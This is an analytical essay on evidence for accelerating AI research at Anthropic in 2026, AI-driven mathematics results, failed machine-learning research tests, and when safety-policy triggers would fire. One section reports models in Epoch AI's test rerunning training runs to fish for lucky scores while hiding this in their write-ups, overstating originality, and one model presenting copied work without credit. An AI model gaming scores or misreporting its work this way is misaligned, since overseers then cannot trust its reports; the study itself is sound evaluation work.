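The best public evidence on the pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica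 (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. During the same period, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Evidence of rapid progress could attract investors and also support his warning, so Anthropic's incentives did not all favour a low number.

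The main weakness is that METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed this evidence because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on the removed material.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it.

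METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

This was more than many informed people had expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. That makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its finding.

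### How test scores become a rate of progress

The public estimate is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, known as AECI. An index of this kind combines many tests into one score per model, using a method called item response theory. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *d*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If *a* is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. A test is therefore a poor measure of models far above its level, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

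The statistician estimates all these numbers together from the available results. Two models can then be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as a chain of other models and tests connects them. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

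Analysts look for acceleration by plotting each model's score against its date and fitting two straight lines that meet at a break. The speed-up is the later line's slope divided by the earlier line's. METR put the break in October 2025. The recent slope on its graph is about 29 points a year, so a speed-up of 1.9 would imply an earlier slope of about 15.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tried other ways of drawing the trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. The later models show a sudden jump when the Mythos series arrived, followed by a more moderate change in slope. METR had rejected the idea of a jump alone, but a jump combined with a steeper slope fits the data quite well.

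| Data and method | Later slope ÷ earlier slope |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's estimates under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Estimate before the newest internal models, as Mowshowitz reports | about 1.7 |
| dprkay: a jump at Mythos and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay: the same, with the new slope starting ten weeks later | 1.69 |

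Almost every row indicates an acceleration, but only some are consistent with a doubling. If METR's confidence interval reflects the odds fairly, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is more worrying than the interval, because it comes from choices that reasonable analysts make differently, and more data from the same tests might not narrow it.

METR offered two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggest, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make it misleading to include those models. Public evidence is not enough to show which explanation is right.

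The ratio of slopes in every row is also meaningful only if a point at the top of the index's scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. Developers write new tests in response to what models can already do, and dprkay suspects this may push the scores towards straight lines regardless of the underlying progress.

### Two weeks of changing positions

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and amended it twice. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the three versions. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

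Companies have legal reasons to list every risk that might matter to investors in a prospectus, so the phrase "may imminently meet" was only weak evidence about the real pace. Anthropic's admission that it had missed an earlier acceleration was stronger evidence, because it described something that had happened.

On 6 November, the day after METR's assessment came out, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. She reduced the acceleration route to two questions: whether progress was twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, and whether automation plausibly explained the speedup. She concluded from METR's report that the answer to both was yes.

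She then worked out how much faster the researchers themselves must have become. If computing power grows as before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumed that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods, so that

pace of finding methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

With no extra computing power, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when people find them faster, so she estimated that labour must now rise about tenfold. Employees had informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

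The estimate is sensitive to the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, the initial range would be about 2.8 to 5.2 times instead of four to nine. Agreement with the employees' reports is also weak support, because METR (2026) had warned in its review of Anthropic's February risk report that it is difficult to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. Cotra's figures show what a doubling would imply about life inside the company. Neither they nor the employees' reports determine whether Anthropic crossed the threshold, because the policy expressly measures progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

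Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and reached the opposite conclusion about that model. According to Zinner, the company wrote in the system card that the model did not seem close to able to substitute for all of Anthropic's research staff. The company did not consider the threshold met, "though this assessment is uncertain", and promised to publish more on the overall trend.

An evaluation by METR (2026), which Anthropic included in the card, supports the first of these judgments. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, largely because of its performance on a test of speeding up a small language model's training. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

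The evaluation provides much less information about acceleration. METR recorded these observations on 23 September, five weeks before it finished its work inside Anthropic, and relied on access to the model and some information from the company. METR's evaluations of individual models are also not audits. METR (2026) stated in its September evaluation of Opus 5.5 that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold.

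The next day, 10 November, Anthropic amended its filing again to say it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It also removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

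On 11 November Mowshowitz objected strongly to the decision on Mythos 5.2, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Anthropic had declined to say that the model met the threshold days after METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, possibly as much as 3. By the time Mowshowitz's post appeared, however, Anthropic had declared the threshold met in its amended filing.

Zinner points out that the two documents can both be correct, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where research is heading. That fits the policy's wording, but it reveals a problem with assessing acceleration in a system card. A year's progress comes from a series of models and the people using them, so a company could truthfully say of each model that it had not doubled the pace by itself. Mowshowitz's objection is therefore stronger as a criticism of Anthropic's method than as proof that Mythos 5.2 crossed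 a threshold.

### Testing the claims against the policy

The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it will "observe or expect". The evidence on whether a doubling has already been observed is almost evenly balanced. The central estimate is slightly below two, and most of the alternatives in the table are lower. Cotra's reading is reasonable if "twice" means "about twice", but the public evidence is also consistent with other readings.

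Anthropic's November determination is much easier to defend as a claim about an expected doubling. If the pace is already near double and still rising, a company can expect a doubling without another year of test scores, since benchmark trends, as Zinner notes, are a lagging indicator.

The disadvantage is that nobody outside Anthropic can check the forecast. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR lists forecasts of future models' results among the material it could not discuss. Anthropic knew more than its critics when it made the determination, but readers have to take most of its reasoning on trust.

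The choice of baseline also matters more than the public argument suggested. Under the July wording, progress must be twice as fast as both the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly and the pace Anthropic would expect without such help. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the other 20% would have raised the pace without AI to 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old one. For progress to be at 1.9 times the old pace, AI would have multiplied the pace without it by only 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6. With the same split, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times its old pace for that multiple to be 2.

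Anthropic probably did not intend this strict reading. Its policy also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, a requirement that would add little if the comparison had already removed every other cause. But the company has not explained how it would calculate the pace without AI, and the method could decide a close case.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It accepted that other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, and called its 80% figure substantially uncertain. Two of the eleven researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

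The writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in a November comment on the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the same change in training. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, and Anthropic's showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. If AI coding tools had added a second acceleration, one might expect the industry's leading edge to have sped up twice, to four times its original pace, but it did not.

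A new training method is a serious alternative explanation because it also explains why the faster pace lasted. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's improvement after its break was roughly linear, so such a method seems able to sustain a faster pace without help from automated researchers. METR and Anthropic both think that AI has become important in keeping the pace up, but METR's reasons are redacted. Under the policy, a substantial role for automation need only be plausible, which it clearly is. Proving the cause would require better evidence.

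The last condition is that a continuing trend would probably bring greater acceleration. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. The index's straight line after October 2025 shows a faster but steady pace, so the index alone gives little support for this condition. dprkay suspects that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026 and reached about 2 only recently, which would fit the condition much better.

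There are also reasons to expect limits. dprkay estimates that AI spending by heavy users among OpenAI's researchers doubled in five weeks to $7,500 a day by mid-August, and that it could double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable. Developers may also be unable to again double the share of training computation used for reinforcement learning.

### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic's own figures leave little doubt that AI now does much of its research. In its August risk report, the company said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing the October filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

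Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) finds that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than double a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, since a model can easily write more code than a task needs.

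According to the filing, daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level, an even larger increase than the earlier figure. Either output rose several-fold in a few months or the two figures measure different things. In both cases, the amount of code is a poor guide to the pace of research.

A more relevant measure is how much of the work Claude directs. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and extrapolated from the company's data that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027.

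If Claude led 26% of the work, that share required no human time, and everything else stayed the same, the staff would finish only 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Most of the tenfold gain in Cotra's estimate would therefore have to come from help with work that people still lead.

### A doubling without a known breakthrough

On the public evidence, Anthropic nearly doubled, and perhaps did double, its pace of progress while its models were still well below its human researchers in ability. Neither METR nor Anthropic has publicly identified a discovery by Claude that caused the change. The redacted evidence could include one, but Claude's known contributions are mostly writing code, running experiments and similar work that someone can specify and check. Competence at such work may be enough to cross a threshold based on the rate of progress.

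Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. A discovery trigger that counted any new scientific result would have fired for this model, though those results have no obvious use in speeding up AI research. A trigger that required a new training method might not have fired, even with progress at twice its old pace.

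Critics of this conclusion can reply that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which leave out research judgement, such as choosing which question to study, noticing that a result is misleading or abandoning a promising idea. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall capabilities, so if judgement is improving more slowly, a doubling on the index overstates the acceleration relevant to the threshold. Lorica also thinks it is unclear how far METR's findings apply to more complex work.

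Slow progress in judgement could also hold back the research. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time on judgement and AI does not help with it. Even if AI made all their other work instant, they would finish only five times as fast. A tenfold gain would require judgement to take up no more than a tenth of their time.

The limit is less strict if researchers can replace some judgement by running many experiments and keeping whatever works. This takes computing power, which Cotra's calculation assumes is growing no faster than before. If the tenfold estimate is right, either judgement was always a small part of the job or Claude is already speeding up that part.

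## Discoveries in mathematics and failures in machine-learning research

In 2026, AI models settled dozens of well-known open problems in mathematics but failed two tests of whether they could do original machine-learning research. The date a discovery trigger fired would therefore have depended heavily on which fields it covered.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about prime numbers in 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) calls it arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's internal Claude models.

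The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how irregularly the primes occur. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros are complex numbers with a real part between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that this real part is always exactly 1/2. If no zero has a real part above θ, the number of primes below *x* differs from a standard estimate by at most about *x*^θ, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. For *x* = 10^24 and θ = 1/2, that is about 10^12.

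Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until, as Alpöge put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. The proof is clear evidence of what an expert mathematician can do with Claude, but weaker evidence that Claude could have found the right approach alone.

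Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had released a weaker result that many mathematicians had also thought out of reach. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century to establish any such limit below 1. In the example above, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of about 10^21, a billion times the error Riemann's hypothesis allows. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to OpenAI's release, Tim Santens wrote that he had considered even this weaker result "complete science fiction".

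### Hundreds of results at once

The release of 6 October contained 372 results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues rate at least three of the results as worthy of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

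Each result took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which cost $100 to $1,000 by a very rough estimate. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the whole campaign cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

djbinder put the wave of results in historical perspective by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell in the six months before December 2026. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. The recent pace is therefore more than sixty times the earlier average.

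djbinder found no evidence that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, even though a model can search through many candidates and needs only one that breaks the conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in OpenAI's release, 78 of the 372, or 21%.

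Ranking problems by mentions has the advantage of keeping obscure puzzles out of the count. In a longer list, Thomas Bloom's catalogue of problems posed by Paul Erdős, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but for some of them people had only rediscovered a solution that was already years old (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A discovery trigger based on such a list could fire without any discovery. This is less likely with the most famous problems, because many specialists would know of an existing solution, but a problem's fame is a poor guide to how original its solution is.

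### New ideas or exceptional execution

Many of the 2026 results reach at least the lowest grade of discovery, a new result by known methods. It is harder to say how many reach a higher grade.

Roman Sauer's reaction to the October release describes a borderline case. His favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a curved space of any dimension) with an object from another branch of mathematics, and then use it where nobody would expect it. He found this trick, and two papers that build on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Although the tool was his own, he called the solutions "deeply creative". Recognising that an existing tool fits a distant problem is more than diligent execution but less than inventing the tool.

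In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas" and has no doubt that mathematicians could use these ideas for other purposes once they understood them. If he is right, some of the results will qualify as new methods, the middle grade of discovery. Establishing this will take time, because the test of a method is whether other people reuse it. The mathematician Henry Wilton expected checking and digesting the proofs to take months.

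I see no comparable evidence for the highest grade, a new conceptual frame.

None of these reactions describes a paradigm shift. People posed all the problems, and Nicholas Williams pointed out that mathematicians also have to "think about what the good conjectures should be in the first place". A paradigm shift usually changes which questions researchers ask, so answers to old questions are unlikely to include one.

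The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is especially hard to grade. A Lean check shows that a proof is correct, not that its ideas are new. Familiar methods had failed for 167 years, so the argument probably contains something original, but it could instead combine existing ideas at a length no person could manage.

### Trying to reinvent a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more direct test of discovery in machine learning, run by Epoch AI. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

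Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one AI chip), worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to do the whole project, from coming up with ideas to running the experiments and analysing the results. Epoch AI measured success as a share of the human method's improvement:

share = (model's method − baseline) / (SDPO − baseline)

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%. But its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that fell outside the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Owen's full report (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which amounts to no useful improvement.

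Both models also overstated their success. They repeated almost identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were, so a person would have had to check everything before using the work.

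Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and these had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. They no longer had to discover the method, but they still could not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial copy of SDPO that it presented without naming the source. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score when Epoch AI gave it the paper. These later attempts failed for lack of competence in carrying out a known method.

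The test has two weaknesses as evidence about the best models. SDPO is a published success, and most human researchers with the same budget would probably not have invented anything as good. Also, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. Its 2% result may therefore be weak evidence about Anthropic's unrestricted models.

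### Two unpublished papers

In a broader task, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data the model was built for. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

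The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to repair one fault in the supporting software. They debugged failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

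The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper scored 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. But the human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, and one paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for any aspect of the work.

The agents went wrong in deciding what to do with those ideas. After small, weak experiments, they dropped ambitious hypotheses for less interesting ones. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. Viet Nguyen, an author of the paper on detecting changes in data, objected that the agent had tried only a few signals before concluding that no useful signal existed.

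AI reviewers working for the agents found many of the same faults, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and left more than half their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at producing it. They couldn't confirm this, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have given the same verdicts.

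A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, but this agent overspent instead, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents did not significantly misrepresent their results, possibly because they had to persuade a reviewer rather than raise a numerical score.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The scores weren't close, so these biases are unlikely to have changed the decision.

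### Why the results differ

The contrast appears even within one family of models. An early version of Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI announced around the start of August, but the released version could not match a training method it already knew.

| | OpenAI's October release | Epoch AI's test | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
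| Number of problems | About 4,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Standard of success | A proof or counterexample | A higher training score | Expert reviewers' approval |
| Resources | About three hours of model use per result | 3,000 GPU-hours per model | Six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time per paper |
| Outcome | 372 full or partial results | 15% and 2% of the human method's gain | Both papers rejected |

Chance could explain some of the difference. If a model had a 9% chance of solving each of three machine-learning problems, the same as OpenAI's model had in mathematics, it would fail at all three about 75% of the time. However, the machine-learning problems should have been easier in one respect, because people had solved them recently and within months, while specialists had failed for decades to solve many of the mathematical problems.

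Whether results can be checked is a better explanation, since models do better in machine-learning research when a program can score each attempt. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system that generated ideas, ran them and learned from the scores found a training method that reached 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard one. Anthropic ran nine automated researchers in parallel on using weak models to supervise stronger ones. Kirgis and colleagues list this work as reporting an improvement over a limited human comparison.

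But Epoch AI's task also had a score, and the models still failed. A training score is a much weaker check than a proof because it varies from run to run. If a researcher repeats the same method ten times, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the typical one, even though the method hasn't improved. Keeping the best of many attempts works well with proofs, but it can produce a false discovery when scores are noisy.

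A fair check therefore needs repeated runs, which cost money. Repetition is more practical when the runs are small, as in the contest described in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*. The aim was to minimise the time needed to train a program to recognise small images. The organisers ran each solution 200 times, which makes the random error in the average about a fourteenth of that in a single run. Fable introduced new ideas, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made "shallow" changes, such as shortening the training schedule.

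For larger experiments, compute seriously limits how many ideas a researcher can test. If one training run takes 30 GPU-hours and judging an idea takes five runs, a budget of 3,000 GPU-hours covers only 20 ideas, whereas a model working on a proof can abandon hundreds of ideas without running an experiment. *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, from the Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering, similarly separates problems across science that reasoning or computation could solve from those that require new measurements, and predicts that most near-term progress will be on the first kind.

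But cost can't explain why Kirgis and colleagues' agents stopped with money left. They failed mainly because of poor judgement, even though people had chosen the main question in all three cases. An open mathematical problem defines exactly what would count as an answer, whereas these agents had to decide which smaller questions to ask, how much evidence was enough and when a negative result meant that the idea was bad. Fable 5.1 had the same difficulty in Epoch AI's test, where it abandoned a method that other researchers had already shown to work.

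### The "growing chasm"

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They argue that most evaluations of progress towards self-improving AI use tasks with easily verified answers and therefore miss much of what research involves. They cite the experiment with unpublished papers in support, but all three worked on that experiment, so it is not independent evidence.

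There is good evidence for a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that six models tried real work tasks from Epoch AI and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's general capabilities index, so the gap is not just a result of testing old models.

It is less clear that the gap is growing. Showing that would require giving comparable open-ended tasks to successive models, and the two-paper experiment covers too short a period. *InnovatorBench* reports impatience and poor resource management in models as old as GPT-5 and Claude 4, so these weaknesses have persisted, which suggests slow progress but does not measure it. Owen and Bye, however, think that recent models do far better on their invention task than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),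 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, which makes any trend in the gap more uncertain.

Another objection is that the gap may matter less for AI research than it seems. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of this research is optimising software and designing and running experiments, and that a great deal of it reduces to software engineering. If so, models could speed up the field without being good at open-ended questions. Kirgis and colleagues accept this possibility and say they don't know how much frontier development depends on the skills they tested. The objection is hard to dismiss because Anthropic's pace of progress nearly doubled with no publicly known breakthrough by a model.

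### When a discovery trigger would have fired

A discovery trigger that covered every field would have fired in 2026, probably by the start of August. OpenAI said that, for at least a decade, no one had made progress on the main result in any of the ten problems Astra solved (Willison, 2026). According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments and people then used it to prepare the manuscripts. That is stronger evidence of independent discovery than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which Alpöge guided the approach.

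Such a trigger would have fired on results with little direct connection to the dangers that safety policies address. Aaronson knew of no immediate practical use for any of the October results. A company could reasonably treat them as a warning that its models might make discoveries in other fields, but Astra's failure to match SDPO suggests that success in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over.

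Whether a trigger limited to AI research would have been met depends on its wording. If it required only a new idea that improved a training record, Fable's entries in the image-recognition contest would probably have met it. If it required a training method as valuable as a leading human-developed one, no publicly known result from 2026 would clearly have met it, though companies may have unpublished results that would.

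A trigger that required only novelty would be too easy to meet. *InnoGym*, a benchmark that scores originality separately from performance, found that some agents produced novel approaches that were too unreliable to bring much improvement. A workable trigger for AI research would therefore also have to specify how much the new method must improve results.

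## How the choice changes when safeguards start

A company can choose a sensible capability threshold and still act too late, because safeguards take time to build and test after a trigger fires. This lead time is one of three quantities that decide whether the safeguards are ready when people need them:

slack = date when severe harm becomes possible − date when the trigger fires − lead time

Positive slack is time to spare, while negative slack means the safeguards are late. The size of the negative slack is how long people could do severe harm with an inadequately protected model.

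In a hypothetical case, safeguards take nine months to build and severe harm becomes possible at month 12. If work starts when models reach reliable competence, at month 0, the safeguards are ready three months before harm is possible. If it starts when models make their first relevant discovery, at month 18, the safeguards are ready at month 27, which is 15 months too late. Faster work could recover at most nine of those 15 months, because the discovery trigger comes six months after harm becomes possible.

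A rate trigger can also come too late. If AI starts speeding up research at month 0 and the company waits for six months of faster progress before acting, the slack is 12 − 6 − 9 = −3 months. Even this estimate is optimistic, because six months at five times the normal pace would produce 30 months' worth of progress, and the harm would probably happen sooner.

### If discovery comes first

Suppose models make the discovery at month 0 and become competent only at month 18. If harm is still possible at month 12, the two results swap. Harm is possible that early only if a discovery is enough to cause it without reliable work, as might be the case for an attack that has to succeed just once. Harm that requires competence could not come before month 18, and if it still follows competence by 12 months, it becomes possible at month 30.

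| Reached at month 0 | Reached at month 18 | Harm requires | Harm possible | Slack with competence trigger | Slack with discovery trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Discovery | Competence | Month 12 | 3 | −15 |
| Discovery | Competence | Discovery | Month 12 | −15 | 3 |
| Discovery | Competence | Competence | Month 30 | 3 | 21 |
| Competence | Discovery | Both | Month 30 | 21 | 3 |

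In every row, safeguards are ready three months early if the company's trigger is the last ability needed for the harm. With the other trigger, they are either 15 months late or 21 months early, depending on which ability arrives first, which nobody can know for certain in advance. Being 21 months early is safe, but it could restrict useful work for almost two years before the harm is possible.

### The case for competence triggers

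The argument for competence triggers has three premises:

- Most severe harm requires known methods carried out reliably.
- Models become competent at this work before they make dangerous discoveries.
- Safeguards take a long time to prepare.

The premise about known methods has good support. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) argues that a person with the right expertise could plausibly make several catastrophic chemical or biological weapons on a fairly modest budget. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it, but a model that could coach novices would remove much of this protection. Karnofsky also cites NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage, largely through two exploits. One used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier.

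The best objection is that most ways of causing severe harm may use known methods while most of the expected damage comes from novel ones, so counting scenarios can't settle the question. Karnofsky thinks an engineered weapon could be significantly more damaging than a natural pandemic. As an invented example, if a novel weapon were a tenth as likely as a known one but did a hundred times the damage, it would account for about 91% of the expected damage from the two.

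The premise that competence comes first is more doubtful. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend a version of it in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do, and only one of the five most important, required nothing beyond abstract reasoning. Researchers also have to handle samples, use equipment, work with other people and keep long projects on course. An AI that could do all of this could also do many ordinary jobs, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to automate a large share of the workforce before it fully automates research.

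They also expect this broad automation to have larger effects. They estimate that formal research accounts for only about a fifth of the annual growth in US labour productivity since 1988 (about 0.4 of 1.9 percentage points). The US spends roughly 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour.

These figures measure economic value, which is a poor guide to danger. A discovery could make a terrible weapon possible and add nothing to productivity. Erdil and Barnett also discuss automating a researcher's whole job, while a discovery trigger may require only one result. The mathematical results of 2026 came before models could meet an employee's standard on ordinary work tasks, so broad competence clearly wasn't necessary for discovery in that field. Erdil and Barnett's order is more plausible for biology, where a good idea still needs months of laboratory testing.

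*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts nearly the opposite order. It argues that companies will increasingly assign their best people to improving the abilities that help with AI research. For a year or two, public models would then perform far below their potential on other work.

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a finer scale for how much AI helps with AI research. On this scale, a "3x AI" helps a company as much as having its employees work three times faster.

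| Level | What the AI is like | Greenblatt's guess at the overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | A fairly junior engineer, but very fast and knowledgeable | 1.6 times normal |
| 10x AI | A median engineer at a leading AI company, with the same advantages | 3.2 times normal |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than top experts at virtually all remote work, at least twice as fast and at most five times as expensive | Very unclear, perhaps 15 times normal |
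| Very generally superhuman AI | Far better than people at virtually all cognitive work | No estimate |

The overall figures are much lower than the labour figures because Greenblatt attributes only two-fifths of AI progress to better software. For a 3x AI, he also assumes that shortages of computing power cancel a quarter of the gain from faster labour. Software then improves 2.5 times as fast, and overall progress is 2/5 × 2.5 + 3/5 = 1.6 times normal.

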